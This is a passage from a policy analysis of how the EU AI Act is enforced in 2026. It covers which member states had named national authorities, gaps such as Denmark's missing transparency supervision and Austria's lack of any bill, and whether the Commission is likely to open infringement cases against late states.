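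Lawmakers added a partial safeguard for certification that was not in the Commission's proposal. Where a product safety law allows a testing body to apply once for approval under both that law and the AI Act, the notifying authority for the product law also handles the AI application, unless the state has named a different one. A certifier of medical devices, for example, could then apply even if its government had not chosen an authority for the AI Act, provided the medical devices law allows the joint application. Bodies already approved under the product laws may also assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, if their approval included checks on their independence and competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for that designation. Neither arrangement helps with stand-alone biometric systems, which fall outside those product laws.

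### How much the missing authorities counted

In the recitals, which give a law's reasons, Parliament and the Council kept the Commission's two explanations almost word for word. They blamed late standards and late national authorities for jeopardising the high-risk rules and raising costs. They urged the Commission to have guidance and other support ready in time, but made no similar appeal to governments that had not named an authority.

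Late standards were clearly a more important reason for the delay than late designation. They prompted the first requests for delay in summer 2025, and the Commission's trigger depended on standards and similar tools. Late designation became part of the argument only after the August 2025 deadline had passed, and the most concrete problem it added was the narrower one of certification. The delay would probably have happened even if all 27 states had named their authorities on time.

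The transparency rules also depend on national authorities, but DIGITALEUROPE noted that no harmonised standards were planned for them. Because guidance was late, it asked for a twelve-month grace period for companies that use AI as well as those that make it. Lawmakers gave four months, only to makers of generative systems already on the market and only for the duty to mark their output. The duty to label a deepfake advertisement still began on 2 August 2026.

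## National enforcement in 2026 and the Commission's response

National authorities gained their powers over prohibited practices and transparency on 2 August 2026, a year after governments were supposed to name them. How many countries had an authority ready by then is unclear because the published lists are based on different criteria.

### How many states had an authority

In March 2026 the Commission's list of single points of contact had eight entries out of 27, as Marcelin noted. These were the seven states that Kroet had reported in September 2025, plus Italy. The Future of Life Institute instead looks at whether a state has designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. This was its count on 17 June 2026:

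| Position | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority designated | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Partly settled (a bill, an announcement or only one kind of authority) | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| No authority designated | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

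The totals of eight and nine look similar, but only five states are in both groups: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia.

The European Commission lists the Consumer Rights Protection Centre as Latvia's contact. The institute counts Latvia as only partly settled because it found a ministry report recommending the centre but no law appointing it. Denmark's law had been in force since August 2025, but its entry on the Commission's list was still blank in April 2026, as were those of Finland, Hungary and Malta. The Commission's list therefore shows which contacts it has accepted and published, while the institute's table shows what governments have done at home.

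The Commission marks a contact with an asterisk if the national decision is not yet final. In April it marked Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, although Slovenia's law had been in force for five months.

The institute's table also suggests that progress almost stopped in early 2026. Eight of the nine states in the top row had adopted their legal acts by the end of 2025, so at most one, Malta, finished in the following six months. The states in the middle row are at very different stages. Spain has had a dedicated AI agency since 2023 and lacks only a notifying authority, whereas Romania had only a government memorandum proposing two bodies.

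*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a survey published on 1 September by the Irish research centre ADAPT, lists 72 regulators in the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It puts only about 7 per cent of the countries, including Bulgaria, in its "pending or undefined" group. But this doesn't show that the others had complied, because the survey classes Austria and Belgium as having centralised supervision based on bodies that neither government had designated by June. The June table is therefore still the better guide to how many states had met the requirement. The survey is more useful for explaining the blanks on the Commission's list, which Cabas Arráiz attributes to the time it takes to process notifications.

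### Denmark's unfinished supervision

Denmark is often counted among the few states that met the deadline. Its Law No 467 of 2025 made the Agency for Digital Government the notifying authority, the coordinating market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. It also made the Data Protection Authority and the Court Administration market surveillance authorities.

A year after the deadline, Denmark had still not decided who would enforce the rules on chatbots and deepfakes. The digital ministry confirmed this in B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a newspaper report published four days after the rules took effect. The previous government had introduced a bill to set up supervision, but it lapsed because of the general election in March 2026. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary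 year, which begins in October.

The 2025 law must therefore have covered only part of the AI Act. It probably dealt with the prohibited practices, the only detailed restrictions on AI systems that applied when it took effect, and left the transparency rules to the second bill. Denmark has designated both kinds of authority, as the institute says, but a country can do that and still have nobody to enforce a particular rule.

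Both consumers' and companies' interests suffered. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said the rules were "not symbolic", yet a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry argued that, since companies can't put off compliance until the next parliamentary year, they should be able to expect authorities that can administer the rules and advise on how to follow them.

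### Austria, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands

Most of the undecided governments were working on legislation. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, the legal scholar Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. The late states differed widely by the summer of 2026, as four countries show.

| State | Legislation | Chosen authorities | Stage reached |
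|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems | A new Commission on Development and Safety of AI for market surveillance; the digital minister as notifying authority | Passed by the lower house on 11 June 2026, awaiting the upper house |
| Germany | AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act | Bundesnetzagentur in both roles | Adopted by the cabinet on 10 February 2026, awaiting both chambers in mid-June |
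| Netherlands | Draft implementing law | Ten existing regulators, each in both roles | Draft published in April 2026 |
| Austria | None | None | No bill by 30 July 2026 |

All but Austria had made progress since July 2025, when Poland and Germany were still drafting their laws and the Netherlands had published no plan. Poland had made the most progress, but it will have the most to do once its law passes because its main supervisor does not yet exist. Germany's bill was further from adoption, but the large regulator it relies on can build on its existing staff and procedures.

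The Dutch draft divides enforcement among ten bodies, including the data protection authority, the financial markets authority and the central bank. The data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate would coordinate the work, with the inspectorate as single point of contact. This follows the AI Act's general approach of using supervisors who already know a sector, but all ten bodies would have to agree on how to interpret the same rules.

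Austria had an obvious candidate in its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, which has run an AI Service Desk since early 2024. A 2023 government plan indicated that the desk would eventually become a market surveillance authority. Austria's Green party complained in a press release of 30 July that the government had spent a year arguing over who should be responsible (Grüne, 2026). Süleyman Zorba, the party's digital spokesperson, said there was still no bill and no date for a public consultation on one. The Greens are in opposition and take credit for creating the desk, so they have an interest in presenting it as ready for the role. But the institute's June table supports their main point, that Austria had no authority.

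### What became enforceable in August 2026

The EU had just postponed the high-risk rules, which would have been the largest part of the national authorities' new work. That left the authorities to enforce the bans on certain AI practices and the transparency duties of Article 50.

The transparency duties differ for makers and users of AI. The maker of a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are dealing with a machine, and the maker of an image generator must put a machine-readable mark in its output. Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes, and they have other duties too. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the example of a shop whose cameras read customers' facial expressions to target advertisements at them. The shop must put up a notice telling customers that an AI system is analysing their emotions.

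If a shop in Vienna installs such cameras without a notice, a customer who finds out has a right to complain under the AI Act, but Austria has no market surveillance authority to take the complaint. The AI Office can't take it either, and the AI Service Desk can explain the rules but can't order the shop to follow them. If the cameras process personal data, the customer can go to the Austrian data protection authority, which can examine whether the shop is allowed to collect the data. That authority can't fine the shop for the missing notice unless the government gives it that role.

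The customer would have slightly better prospects with a chatbot sold across the EU. An authority in Ireland or Italy can investigate the version sold in its country, and must inform the Commission and the other member states of any measure it takes. The maker might then correct the product everywhere. With the shop's cameras, the breach and the company responsible are both in Austria, so a foreign authority has little reason or power to intervene.

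On 2 December 2026, the grace period for marking the output of older generative systems ended, and a ban added to the Act by the 2026 amendments took effect. The ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. Existing criminal law still applies in a country without an AI authority, but nobody there can use the AI Act's powers against a company that offers such a system.

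More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed the Commission's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content. They may comply even without a national regulator. But the code is voluntary, and a shop or advertising agency that ignores the rules is unlikely to have signed it.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission has carried out the most visible enforcement so far. On 2 August it gained powers over general-purpose models that it does not share with national authorities. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of global turnover. By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including their number and how the companies had changed their security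 in response.

Much less is visible at national level. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that governments exchanged experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices at the AI Board's meeting in Brussels on 18 November, but it mentions no investigation or fine. Some authorities had therefore begun work, though a regulator may not announce a case until it reaches a decision. Three and a half months is also a short time to receive a complaint, obtain a company's documents and hear its defence.

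There is also little evidence about resources. The next national reports on the authorities' money and staff are not due until August 2027. The best available figure is for the Commission, whose unit for evaluating AI models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). If the Commission struggles to staff the work, a small national regulator with a broader range of products to supervise may well struggle too, but this is an inference from the Commission's position and does not establish the situation in any one country.

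### Whether the Commission has taken legal action

The Commission warns on its website that it may open an infringement procedure against a state that missed the 2025 deadline. The procedure starts with a letter of formal notice, which usually gives the government two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission can send a reasoned opinion, which formally explains how the state is breaking EU law. It can then take the case to the Court of Justice.

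The Commission announces what it considers its key infringement decisions in packages several times a year. In the package of 8 July 2026, eleven months after the deadline, the European Commission (2026) announced no case under the AI Act. Its digital economy section contains only the decision to take Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court for failing to notify laws that fully implement NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive. This does not rule out a less prominent letter that was left out of the package, or a later one, since further packages followed in the autumn.

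In the same package, the Commission did act on similar failures under other laws. It sent letters to Spain, France and Latvia because they had not notified all their national rules on penalties and enforcement under DORA, a regulation on the digital security of banks and other financial firms. It also sent Bulgaria a letter for several failures under the law on explosives precursors, including not designating an authority.

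The closest precedents are two regulations that, like the AI Act, required governments to name authorities.

| Law | Authorities due | Letters sent | States | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Governance Act | September 2023 | May 2024 | 18 | About 8 months |
| Deforestation Regulation | 30 December 2023 | 19 November 2026 | 4 | Almost 35 months |

The Commission sent letters to 18 states, named by Agence Europe, for failing to appoint a body responsible for the Data Governance Act, which sets rules for sharing data. About seven months later, in December 2024, it sent reasoned opinions to ten states. Had the Commission moved at the same pace after the August 2025 deadline, it would have sent letters under the AI Act in April 2026.

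Of the 18 states that lacked one or both kinds of AI authority in June 2026, 14 had also received a letter about the Data Governance Act. This overlap is only weak evidence that some states are habitually late, because two-thirds of all member states were late in each case, and an overlap of about 12 would be expected by chance.

The Commission acted much more slowly in the deforestation case. According to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026), it sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland almost three years after the deadline for naming authorities. At that pace, the first letters under the AI Act would arrive in the middle of 2028. But the EU had postponed the deforestation law's duties for companies, which made naming authorities less urgent. The AI Act is only partly comparable, because the EU postponed its high-risk rules but the prohibitions and most transparency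 duties already apply.

The Commission sent Bulgaria a letter opening a case even though Bulgaria had designated authorities for every product under the deforestation law except rubber. By the same standard, any of the 12 partly settled states that has named a market surveillance authority but no notifying authority could expect a letter too.

### Patience or legal action

The Commission prefers to start with cooperation and, according to its annual enforcement report, turns to stronger enforcement when cooperation with member states fails (The Brussels Times, *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued*, 2026). For most of the year after the deadline, EU lawmakers were negotiating changes to the AI Act, including which systems national authorities would supervise. A government could reasonably want to know the result before settling its regulators' powers. Several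 bills were also moving through national parliaments, and a Commission letter to Poland in June would have arrived just as the lower house passed the Polish bill.

A letter could also push a government to designate an authority without giving it staff or complete powers. Denmark's experience shows that a state can easily meet the formal requirement and still leave a gap.

These arguments weakened after July 2026. The amended law settled the division of work and left the 2025 deadline unchanged. People have since had a right to complain, but some of them can't use it. Patience is also harder to justify with Austria, which had no bill to wait for, than with Poland.

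Some evidence suggests that the Commission's letters work. Member states had until 21 December 2025 to write a directive on intelligent transport systems into national law. The Commission sent letters to 20 late states in January 2026, and by July half of them had notified it of their laws. Some would have done so anyway, but a letter gives ministers a deadline and a legal risk to cite when a bill is competing for parliamentary time.

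A state could be fined sooner under that directive than under the AI Act. When a state fails to notify the Commission of the laws that implement a directive, the Commission can ask for financial penalties the first time it goes to court. The AI Act is a regulation, so the Court would first have to rule that the state had broken EU law, and could impose a penalty only in a second case if the state still did not comply. This can take years. In 2019 the Commission registered a case over Belgium's late payments to businesses. It won a judgment in June 2025 and sent another letter in July 2026 because part of the country still did not comply.

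If the Commission sent its first AI Act letters in January 2027 and moved to the next stage as soon as each two-month period ended, it could go to court around May. It took much longer over the Data Governance Act, and a judgment would take more time after that. The Court is therefore unlikely to rule before 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment begin. From that day, some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and send the results to their market surveillance authority.
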